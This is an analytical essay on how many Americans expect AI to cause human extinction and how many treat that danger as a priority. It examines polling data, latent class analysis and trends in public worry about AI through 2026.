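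Open questions avoid that problem, since people can't name AI just by agreeing with the pollster. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on a survey in which 300 Americans, recruited through Prolific, listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Of these, 24% mentioned AI or something close to it, such as robots, up from about 7% in the Observatory's earlier research. With 300 people, the margin of error is about five points, far too small to explain the rise. This is evidence that many people really do see AI as a possible cause of extinction, though it doesn't show that they think it probable.

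Surveys can also undercount believers, since some people may play down their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To look for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% of respondents held that view themselves. Elsey and Moss couldn't tell whether respondents were attributing to others a belief they didn't want to admit or were just bad at guessing.

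The wording of the answers probably causes more undercounting than embarrassment does, since "almost certain" leaves out people who only think catastrophe likely. Suppose that only half of the high-probability group chose that answer in Politico's survey, and that 10% of everyone else chose it by mistake. The true size of the group would then be 17.5%, almost exactly the poll's 17%. But nearly half of the people in the 17% wouldn't belong to the group, and half of the group would be missing from it. Any description of the age, politics or other opinions of the 17% would therefore partly describe people outside the group.

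## Can people be sorted into distinct groups by what they believe about AI?

Yes, but researchers have so far grouped the public by how much they worry about AI's everyday harms, or by the risks and benefits they expect, not by whether they expect catastrophe. The surveys they used didn't ask about extinction. The same method could still help find people who expect catastrophe, because it uses several answers from each person, so one careless reply matters less.

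### How latent class analysis works

The data are a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. The analyst assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that all members of a class have the same chance of giving a given answer to each question.

Suppose that 40% of people are worriers and 60% are calm, and that a survey asks whether they are very concerned about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and bias. A worrier has an 80% chance of saying yes to each question, and a calm person has a 20% chance. The share who say yes to all three is then:

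0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.205 + 0.005 = 21%

Overall, 44% say yes to any one question. If the three answers were unrelated, only 0.44³, or about 9%, would say yes to all three. The answers go together in the population only because it mixes two kinds of people. Within a class they are unrelated, so knowing that a worrier is concerned about privacy doesn't help to predict what that worrier will say about jobs. Statisticians call this assumption *local independence*. It allows them to multiply the probabilities, and the general formula is:

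P(a person's answers) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | class k) × P(answer 2 | class k) × …

Here πₖ is the share of people in class k, and Σₖ means adding up the results for every class.

In real research the analyst has only the answers and must infer the classes from them. A computer program starts with random guesses about the size of each class and how its members answer. It calculates each person's chance of belonging to each class, uses those chances to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The program can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so researchers run it from hundreds or thousands of starting points.

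The results also show how uncertain each person's placement is. In the example, someone who says yes to all three questions has a 98% chance of being a worrier (0.205 / 0.21). Someone who says yes to two has a 73% chance, so classifying all such people as worriers would misplace more than a quarter of them.

The analyst also has to choose the number of classes. Adding a class almost always improves the fit, so a common measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), includes a penalty for complexity:

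BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + p × ln(n)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the answers, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. Other tests check whether adding a class improves the fit more than chance would. These measures often disagree. In *Multiple Risk in Pregnancy*, a study of mothers and infants, four of them each indicated a different number of classes in the same data (two, three, four and six). Researchers therefore also consider whether the classes make sense, and many require each class to contain at least 5% of the sample.

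### Four classes of worry about AI

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied this method to 5,255 adults' answers to nine questions, using a Pew Research Center probability sample from August 2024. The three civil engineers wanted to know whether people's views of AI were related to their views of road safety. Six questions asked how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job losses. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

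| Class | Share of adults | Usual answer to the six questions about concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No usual answer, but about half were "not too" or "not at all" concerned |

None of the nine questions was about extinction or AI escaping human control, so "Extreme Alarm" means intense worry about things like privacy, jobs and bias. Members had a 94% chance of being extremely concerned about impersonation and about misuse of personal information, and a 74% chance of being extremely concerned about jobs. A pessimist who thinks AI is overhyped and could never threaten humanity could easily be in this group, so the 29% is not an estimate of how many people expect catastrophe.

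The name "AI Ambivalent" is also misleading, because this class is the least worried. Its members were the most likely to trust AI (38%) and to be more excited than concerned about it (44%).

Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind, not just in level of concern. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since each of the three larger classes consists mostly of people who favoured one answer option. The method could have divided a continuous range of concern into groups, or picked out people who habitually choose the strongest answer. Local independence, the assumption that answers to different questions are unrelated within a class, also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The researchers attribute this partly to the answer scale shared by the six questions about concerns. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the scale itself helped to shape the classes.

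People in the Extreme Alarm class rated each of the six driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other class did. The researchers think this shows that a broader worldview shapes how people see many different risks. Here too, a habit of choosing the strongest answer would also produce this pattern.

Answers to a question comparing AI with human drivers are better evidence that the classes differ in more than how worried they are. The Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers the most, but if the classes differed only in worry, the most alarmed people would be expected to. The researchers attribute this result to distrust of AI, but in their own data only 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 79% of the Extreme Alarm class.

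Age, sex, race, income and politics explained very little about which class people belonged to. The clearest difference was that men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's.

### How the usual rules can discard a small group

Rafe and colleagues tried models with one to seven classes. In the table, entropy measures how clearly a model separates people into classes. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.80.

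| Classes | BIC | Improvement from adding the last class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,067 | 3,598 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 98,939 | 1,128 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 98,252 | 687 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 97,686 | 566 | 0.798 |
| 7 | 97,584 | 102 | 0.789 |

BIC was still improving at seven classes. The researchers chose four partly because the gains shrank after four, although they shrank far more sharply after six. Five classes scored better than four on both measures in the table. A fifth class adds 31 parameters, which raises the BIC penalty by about 266 points (31 × ln 5,255), but the fit improved by about 950.

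They rejected the five-class model because its smallest class held only 1.5% of the sample, or about 79 people, which was below their 5% minimum. *Leisure time patterns of children with and without disabilities* justifies the same minimum as a way to keep results stable. A few people with odd answers can create a tiny class that another sample wouldn't contain.

There is no reason to think those 79 people expected catastrophe. None of the questions could have shown whether they did, and some of the 79 may have answered carelessly. But in a survey that did ask about extinction, the same 5% minimum could hide a small group of believers. If 3% of adults were committed believers, a sample of this size would include about 158 of them, enough for a rough description. A class made up of only those people would fall below the minimum, and the analyst would probably merge them into a larger class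 of worried people.

Common checks on the results wouldn't reveal the loss of a small class. Rafe and colleagues repeated their analysis nine times, leaving out a different question each time, and accepted the four classes as stable because no class changed by more than 10 percentage points (the largest change was 8.5). That tolerance may be acceptable for a class of 43%, but it is too wide to help find a class of 3%.

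The model's errors in assigning people to classes would add to the problem. Its estimated accuracy ranged from 86% for Concerned Pragmatists to 95% for the AI Ambivalent, so people misplaced from the large classes could easily outnumber the real members of a very small one.

### Risks and benefits together

Measuring worry alone can't distinguish people who think AI is dangerous because it is powerful from people who think it is harmful and useless. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) sorted 2,700 American adults by both the benefits and the risks they expected. In the survey, from early 2020, respondents rated how likely five good and five bad outcomes were, from "not at all likely" to "certain". These ratings are closer to probability estimates than the answers to Pew's questions about concern are.

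A third of the public were "negative", expecting more risk than benefit, and 29% were "ambivalent", expecting a lot of both. Another 24% were "tepid", expecting slightly more benefit than risk, and the rest expected moderate or low levels of both. Rafe and colleagues instead use "ambivalent" for the people who worry least.

Someone who expects a very capable AI to overpower humanity might well be in the ambivalent group, while someone who thinks AI is overhyped would more likely be in the negative one. The survey's items didn't include extinction, so its results can't confirm this. People could agree with the closest item, that AI would "change what it means to be human", without expecting extinction.

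Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American AI scientists the same questions. On average, they rated the risks about as likely as the public did, but the benefits much more likely. On the seven-point scale, they rated the chance that AI would improve people's health at 5.3, while the public rated it at 4.0. To sort the scientists into classes, Bao combined "likely", "very likely" and "certain" into one category. This simplifies the model, but in a survey about extinction, combining those answers would hide the difference between people who think extinction is likely and people who are sure of it.

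In 2025 Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a later version of this comparison. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report its results:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
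| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The indifferent profile is below 5% in both samples, so researchers do sometimes keep very small groups.

However, the results depend heavily on the choice of model. In Bao's 2022 analysis, 21% of the scientists were sceptical and 9% were roughly in the ambiguous group. The later figures are 9.5% and 28.8% respectively. Both versions seem to use the same survey of scientists, in which case nobody's opinion had changed. The size of a class partly reflects the analyst's decisions, so a figure such as 21% sceptical is less precise than it looks.

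The public data in *Whose AI?* also predate ChatGPT. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison again found mixed views of risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 report, but it didn't sort people into groups again.

### The model from climate opinion

Much of this work follows a project on climate change known as the Six Americas. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) sorted 2,164 American adults, surveyed in late 2008, by their answers to 36 questions and found six groups: the Alarmed (18%), Concerned (33%), Cautious (19%), Disengaged (12%), Doubtful (11%) and Dismissive (7%).

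Besides worry, these questions covered how certain people were that global warming was happening, when they thought it would start to harm Americans, how important it was to them personally, and what priority they thought the president and Congress should give it. They also covered what people had done about it, such as contacting officials or avoiding companies that weren't cutting emissions. "Alarmed" therefore combines belief, worry and behaviour, which makes it much closer to the idea of a committed believer than "Extreme Alarm" is.

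Only about one in four of the Alarmed had contacted an elected official about global warming in the previous year. Since the Alarmed were 18% of adults, those who had done so were about 4.5%. They would have been too few to form a separate class under a 5% minimum, even though global warming had been in the news for decades.

The number of groups depends partly on researchers' judgement here too. A seven-group model fitted slightly better, but Maibach and colleagues chose six because the groups were easier to interpret. *The Five Canadas of Climate Change* adapted the approach for Canada and used five.

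The six global warming groups are fairly stable in size over short periods. In two national surveys taken within a month of each other, the Alarmed made up 13% and 14%, and no other group differed by more than three points. Their sizes do change over longer periods, and *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* reports that the Alarmed grew from 15% in 2014 to 26% in 2024. *Attitudes to climate change risk* examines how people in Britain moved between attitude classes from 2012 to 2020. A similar study of AI could show whether people who expect catastrophe continue to do so.

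Once researchers have established the groups, they can use a much shorter survey to place new people in them. Maibach and colleagues used 15 of the original questions and put 84% of people in the right group, but only 60% of the Doubtful. Yale University and George Mason University's *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022* describes a version with four questions. A short survey about AI would be practical too, but researchers would first have to run a long one to establish the groups.

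### Personality and loneliness

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano also looked at which personal traits go with pessimism about AI, surveying 402 Americans in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. People who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to negative emotions) tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology tended to view it more favourably.

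*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Because survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content (acquiescence bias), this disagreement is more convincing than agreement would have been.

These findings don't show that people with a high p(doom) are lonely or neurotic. Despite the study's title, the statements Hedrih quotes measure worry and sentiment, not probability. Neurotic people worry more about most things, so they would almost inevitably be more likely to agree with a statement beginning "I worry". A correlation also doesn't show whether loneliness makes people more pessimistic about AI or something else affects both.

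The sample was also limited to volunteers from Prolific. The researchers had half of them chat with a bot for at least ten minutes before the survey, which may have changed their answers. If 3% of the participants were committed believers, that would be only about 12 people, far too few to reveal a typical personality.

### Questions that would identify committed believers

A better survey would measure belief, worry and commitment separately. It would begin with an open question about people's main concerns, before any mention of AI could influence their answers.

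| Measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Priority | Which problems concern you most? (In people's own words, followed later by a ranking that includes catastrophe from AI) |
| Probability | What is the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction, or permanently end human control of the future, by 2100? (With "I have no idea" as a separate option) |
| Time horizon | What is the chance by 2035, and by 2050? |
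| Confidence | Is that figure a considered estimate, a rough idea or a guess? |
| Worry | How often in the past month have you worried about this? |
| Action | In the past year, have you given money, contacted a politician, or changed your work or savings because of this danger? |

The action question should ask for details, because people can easily tick a box for something they haven't done. It could also include an action that hardly anyone has taken, to identify people who tick everything. A question about how capable people expect AI to become would help identify hype sceptics, since experts in Field's survey who saw AI as a mere tool also tended to dismiss catastrophic risks.

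Pollsters should then put the same questions to the same people a few months later, and count only those who qualify both times. With the 3% group and the error rates from the earlier example (90% of members counted, along with 5% of everyone else), and if the errors are independent, the poll would count:

Real members: 0.03 × 0.9² = 2.4% of the sample

False positives: 0.97 × 0.05² = 0.2% of the sample

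About 9% of those counted would be false positives, down from nearly two-thirds, but the pollster would miss 19% of the real members.

The analyst should define a committed believer before seeing the answers. The definition could be someone who gives a probability above 50% in both surveys, doesn't call it a guess, and either names AI among their main concerns or has acted on the danger. Counting people this way needs no minimum class size, so a group of 1% or 2% would show up in the results instead of being merged into a larger one. With 5,000 respondents, the margin of error on a 3% group would be about half a percentage point. Latent class analysis could then show whether these people also differ from everyone else in their other answers or are just at the far end of a continuous range.

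## How many of those who expect catastrophe treat it as a priority?

Perhaps one in fourteen. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, discussed a further figure: 25% of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Subtraction gives the share who did both:

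27% − 25% = 2%

The same three figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The 2% is about 60 people, and rounding makes it very uncertain. Before rounding, the 27% could have been anywhere from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anywhere from 24.5% to 25.5%. The overlap could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 3%, not counting a sampling error of about half a point either way.

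Some of the 60 may also be in the overlap because they answered at random. Suppose 5% of the sample clicked at random, half of those people chose an answer that counted as "likely", and everyone picked two issues from a list of 15. About 0.3% of the sample would land in the overlap by chance (0.05 × 0.5 × 2/15), or a sixth of the people in it.

This overlap is the closest the polls come to counting committed believers, but it is an imperfect measure. Voters ranked AI as a whole, so a programmer who thinks AI will probably end humanity could have chosen it because AI might take their job next year. The overlap also misses anyone who gives money to prevent a catastrophe but votes based on health care.

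### Do people who prioritise AI expect extinction more often?

About a third (2/6) of the 6% who put AI in their top two call extinction likely, compared with 27% of all voters. The figures are too coarse to establish this modest difference, though it is in the direction one would expect. If the share of voters who do both is really 1% and the 6% is really 6.5%, the third falls to 15%. If they are really 3% and 5.5%, it rises to 55%. Even with exact percentages, the margin of error on the third would be about seven points, because only about 180 people put AI in their top two.

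If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.27 × 0.06, or 1.6% of voters, which rounds to 2%. The published results are therefore what we would see if expecting extinction had no effect on whether a person prioritises AI, but they are also compatible with a fairly strong effect.

About two-thirds of the voters who care most about AI didn't call extinction likely, so many of them are probably concerned about something else. A politician would probably be wrong to assume that "AI voters" are mostly afraid of extinction.

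### Is a place in the top two too strict a test?

A person can sincerely believe that AI will probably end humanity and still rank the cost of living first, because a catastrophe expected around 2070 is less pressing than this month's rent. The title of Jain's discussion describes the 25% as people who "don't care", but their answers don't show that, because voters still care about an issue they rank third.

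Other pollsters have used easier tests. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how many registered voters called each of 16 issues very important to their vote in the November elections. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers an AP-NORC poll about what the next Congress should do. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* uses a stricter test, in which Americans name the country's most important problem in their own words.

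| Test | Share for AI | Share for the economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words (Gallup, September 2026) | 1%, for all computers and technology | 31%, for all economic problems |
| Top two issues (The Argument, May to June 2026) | 6% | Not published with the result for AI |
| New AI laws among the highest priorities for Congress (AP-NORC, October 2026) | About 40% | About 80% |
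| Very important to my vote (Pew, October 2026) | 44% | 84% |

The choice of test matters a great deal. If the 27% of voters who expect extinction called AI very important at the same rate as everyone else (44%), about 12% of voters would hold both views, six times the overlap in The Argument's poll. In principle, the overlap could be as high as 27%.

But "very important" is an easy test to pass. The percentages for Pew's 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI came eleventh, behind abortion and gun policy. With a looser test, more people count as prioritising AI, but AI doesn't rank much higher among the issues.

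The 44% also includes people who care about AI for other reasons. In the same survey, 61% of voters said they disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% said they liked such leaders. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% among supporters of Republican candidates. Yet in Politico's September poll, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The polls asked different people, but the contrast suggests that much of the importance voters give to AI has little to do with extinction.

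Comparing groups of voters instead of issues is a fairer test of the objection. The cost of living competes with AI for everyone's top two places, so a strict ranking should lower the share who put AI there among believers and non-believers alike. In The Argument's poll, about 7% of those who called extinction likely put AI in their top two (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). If expecting extinction usually pushed AI up a person's list, the gap should be wider. Because of rounding, though, believers could be anywhere from half to three times as likely as others to prioritise AI.

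A low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is insincere. But there is still little support for the idea that a large share of the public treats extinction from AI as one of its main concerns. Even if believers ranked AI in their top two at three times the rate of other voters, only about one believer in nine would do so.

### What people mention without being asked about AI

Unlike rankings, Gallup's question doesn't prompt people with AI as an option. When Gallup (2026) asked a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026, fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology. The share reached 1% in August and September, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, but it had also been 1% in April.

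Gallup asks about problems facing the country today, so it may undercount people who worry about extinction, which is a danger to the whole world and may be decades away. But a wide gap between alarm and priority is not unique to AI. In September, just as few Americans (1%) named the environment, pollution or climate change, even though researchers had classed 26% of Americans as "Alarmed" about global warming two years earlier.

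People name AI far more often when the question mentions extinction. In open-ended surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, the share of Americans who named AI among the most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. In the latest survey, in 2026, it was 34%.

With 300 people in each survey, the margin of error on the latest ten-point rise is about seven points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The 34% figure is less reliable than the trend. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that the figure means little on its own.

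European results are another reason for caution about the level. *Polls and surveys*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, reports that the Observatory found 19% in Britain and 19% in the Netherlands (up from 11%). Rethink Priorities, with a much larger British sample, found only 9% in Britain. The Observatory counted general mentions of computers as AI and Rethink Priorities didn't, which may explain a little of the difference.

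The Observatory's question prompts people to think about extinction, and 34% then think of AI, whereas only 1% raise AI in response to Gallup's open question. This gap is informative even if both figures are rough. Most of the 34% seem to find AI a plausible cause of extinction but don't often think about what might cause it.

Pew's open question falls between these two because it mentioned AI but not extinction. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% of a probability sample of 5,023 adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high in June 2025. Pew asked those people the main reason for their rating and sorted the answers into categories, with some answers fitting more than one. The last column converts each share into a percentage of all adults.

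| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who did | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| It becomes harder to know what is true | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People may use AI for crime or other harm | 11% | 6% |

Only some of the 10% who wrote about control can have meant a machine takeover. One man whose answer Pew quotes under that heading expected society to be too slow to regulate AI and worried about "upheaval", not extinction. But Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that a notable share of the answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, when people could name any risk of AI, they most often wrote about lazier thinking and weaker relationships.

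### Why people call extinction likely and then rank it low

One explanation is that many of them had no view until a pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, a minority kept a steady position while the rest changed sides seemingly at random. Converse concluded that many people without an opinion invent one on the spot because they think the interviewer expects it.

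People may well make up their answers about extinction from AI on the spot. Few have had any reason to estimate how likely it is, but films have given nearly everyone a picture of it, whereas Yam said she couldn't remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone. A voter who has never thought about the question can therefore answer "likely" within seconds, and the answer will sound like a belief. Most voters have already thought about which issues matter to them, so the invented belief doesn't show up when they rank issues.

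Converse also described groups of voters with firm views on a particular subject. Krosnick (1990) developed this idea of "issue publics" in *Government policy and citizen passion*. He found that Americans vary greatly in how much a given policy issue matters to them personally. Those who care deeply about an issue think about it often, see candidates as far apart on it and choose between candidates accordingly. Their views on it are also very stable over time. Krosnick pictured the American public as many small groups, each passionate about a single issue, with most people belonging to very few of them.

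On this view, a group as small as 2% could be an ordinary issue public, while many more people give the same answer without caring much about it. If so, the 2% should give the same answers six months later and say that they think about the danger often. Voting would be a weaker test, because later researchers have found only inconsistent evidence that people vote on the issues they call important.

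Krosnick also traced membership of these groups to self-interest, social identity and cherished values. Self-interest usually draws in people with a special stake in an issue, as farmers have in farm subsidies. Extinction would kill everyone, so no group has more reason than another to organise against it. That leaves social identity and values, so we might expect committed believers to cluster in particular professions and circles of friends.

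Other people may believe what they say but think the danger is far off. Suppose a voter puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 60% and thinks the risk is the same every year. The chance during the two years of the next Congress is then about 2.4%. By the technical definition of risk, that is still enormous, at nearly 200 million expected deaths. But the shock experiments described earlier showed that fear depends much more on how near and vivid an outcome seems than on its odds, and a high grocery bill seems nearer and more vivid than extinction.

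Jain similarly argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs point to another result from their poll, in which voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't reveal how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, the 2% could grow quickly after a disaster short of extinction.

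*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists further barriers: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience that helps them picture extinction. In its test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The test measured which messages might move people to act, not how many of them already thought extinction likely. Its results suggest that telling people about the danger of extinction is a poor way to turn belief into commitment.

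Feeling powerless probably matters too. Yam pointed out that people chose to use the internet, whereas many don't know when they are dealing with AI. In a Pew survey, 61% of Americans said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. A voter who thinks nobody can stop AI, like the retired engineer described earlier, has little reason to vote on the issue. Someone who thinks a catastrophe can be prevented, but distrusts both the companies and the government, might also see little reason to.

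Asking the same voters again, and asking whether they think anything can be done, would help to distinguish between these explanations. People who made up their answer on the spot should often give a different one the second time, while people who feel powerless or think the danger is distant should repeat theirs.

### How many people act on the danger

Actions such as signing a petition are harder to fake than survey answers, but harder to interpret. The best-known petition is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company within months. The letter warned about losing control of civilisation, but also about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so people could sign it for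 different reasons.

Signatures therefore measure support for a demand, whatever the signers believe about doom. PauseAI reports that in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%, while the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7% to 15%. If the two later figures come from the same respondents, at least 51% of them supported a pause without naming AI, which is about three-quarters of the pause's supporters.

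A petition can also miss nearly everyone who expects catastrophe. Two percent of the roughly 170 million registered voters in the United States is about 3.4 million people. Even if every signer of the 2023 letter had belonged to that group, they would have made up less than 1% of it. Many of the others had probably never heard of the letter, and some may have come to expect catastrophe only after 2023.

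Climate change offers a rough guide to how many might do something more demanding, such as contacting an elected official. Roughly one in four of the Alarmed had done so about global warming. If the same share of the 2% had done so about AI, that would be 0.5% of voters, or some 850,000 people, and 15 of the 3,008 voters in The Argument's sample. This estimate is probably too high, because climate campaigners had spent decades building organisations that make it easy to write to a politician, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that warnings about extinction from AI have not yet produced any sustained mobilisation.

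## Does the group expecting catastrophe grow when the public sours on AI?

The group expecting catastrophe probably did not grow much as the public soured on AI, at least up to spring 2026. In April 2023, 19% of Americans were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and three years later 18% were. This evidence is indirect, because the questions that pollsters have repeated for years measure sentiment and worry, not how likely people think catastrophe is.

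### Four questions with a history

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys cover a single moment. Four questions in American surveys have run long enough to be useful.

Three surveys measure public sentiment about AI. The Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results since 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a question from Gallup and Bentley University about whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2025) tracks whether people expect AI's effects on society to be negative.

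The fourth is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and a smaller YouGov (2023) survey repeated the question that November. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | Negative effect on society (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction (YouGov) |
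|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 34% (December) | 36% (November to December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 46% (spring) | 45% (spring) |

The question wording is consistent enough for these comparisons. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, a description that later versions dropped. The big jump came after that change, between December 2022 and August 2023, so the new wording can't explain it.

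YouGov has barely changed its extinction question, but it has changed which people it surveys. The 2023 surveys in the table covered all adults, while those of June 2025 and spring 2026 covered only citizens. Non-citizens are less than a tenth of American adults, so even if their answers differed from citizens' by 20 points, leaving them out would shift the total by less than two points. The question was also the last of three in April 2023, whereas in spring 2026 it followed many other questions about AI, including some about 15 other possible harms. YouGov's 2023 test, described earlier, suggests that this matters little.

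Recent YouGov surveys have margins of error of about four points, so results from two of them must differ by nearly six points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both large enough, but the rise from 43% to 45% could be due to chance.

### Do sentiment and fear of extinction move together?

Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose by 13 points and the share concerned about extinction rose by seven. Both then levelled off.

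In 2025, other concerns about AI rose along with concern about extinction. Between March and June, the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the shares for dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face conversations also rose five points each. YouGov found similar levels the following spring, so an unusually gloomy sample in June probably doesn't explain the increases. This looks more like growing pessimism about AI in general than the spread of a particular belief about catastrophe. However, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

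The figures barely changed over the full three years. Pew's figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and the Bentley-Gallup and YouGov extinction figures were each one point lower. The period when Pew's figure rose by 14 points would have been the best test, but YouGov's extinction series began in the middle of it.

Most people who think AI will probably kill everyone would presumably be very concerned about it, so the strongest answers to the extinction question are the most relevant to this group. The share of people giving those answers was 19% in April 2023, 18% in November 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. Allowing for sampling error, the change over the three years was probably between a four-point fall and a two-point rise. A large influx of believers is therefore unlikely, unless the new believers were as untroubled as the retired engineer or replaced other worried people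 who had calmed down.

Overall figures can stay steady while opinion within groups changes a lot. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%).

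Both measures rose on the left. On the right, unease about AI in daily life fell 14 points, while worry about extinction fell one point. The groups and dates don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

General pessimism about AI and fear of extinction differ even more clearly by age. In 2023, adults under 30 were the least likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (42%, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over), yet they were twice as likely as the oldest group to be concerned about extinction. If fear of extinction were just an extreme form of disliking AI, the oldest group should have been more afraid. Bogus respondents may have inflated the figure for young adults, but they would have to account for more than half of it to reverse the order.

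Young adults have since soured on AI in daily life too, and 55% were more concerned than excited about it in 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of young adults who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, while the national share fell.

The two attitudes also diverge among people who use AI a lot, who tend to like AI but are more concerned about extinction than non-users are. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. But in June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad. Some of the concerned users may be careless respondents who report using, and worrying about, whatever they are asked about. Still, it makes sense that people who find AI impressive would see both more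 promise and more danger in it.

### The autumn of 2026

After a summer of AI security incidents, the warnings became much more direct in September. According to Blaze Media, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also favoured pacing development. The Russian news agency Interfax reports in *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* that President Trump saw no threat in AI, while Democrats called for tighter control.

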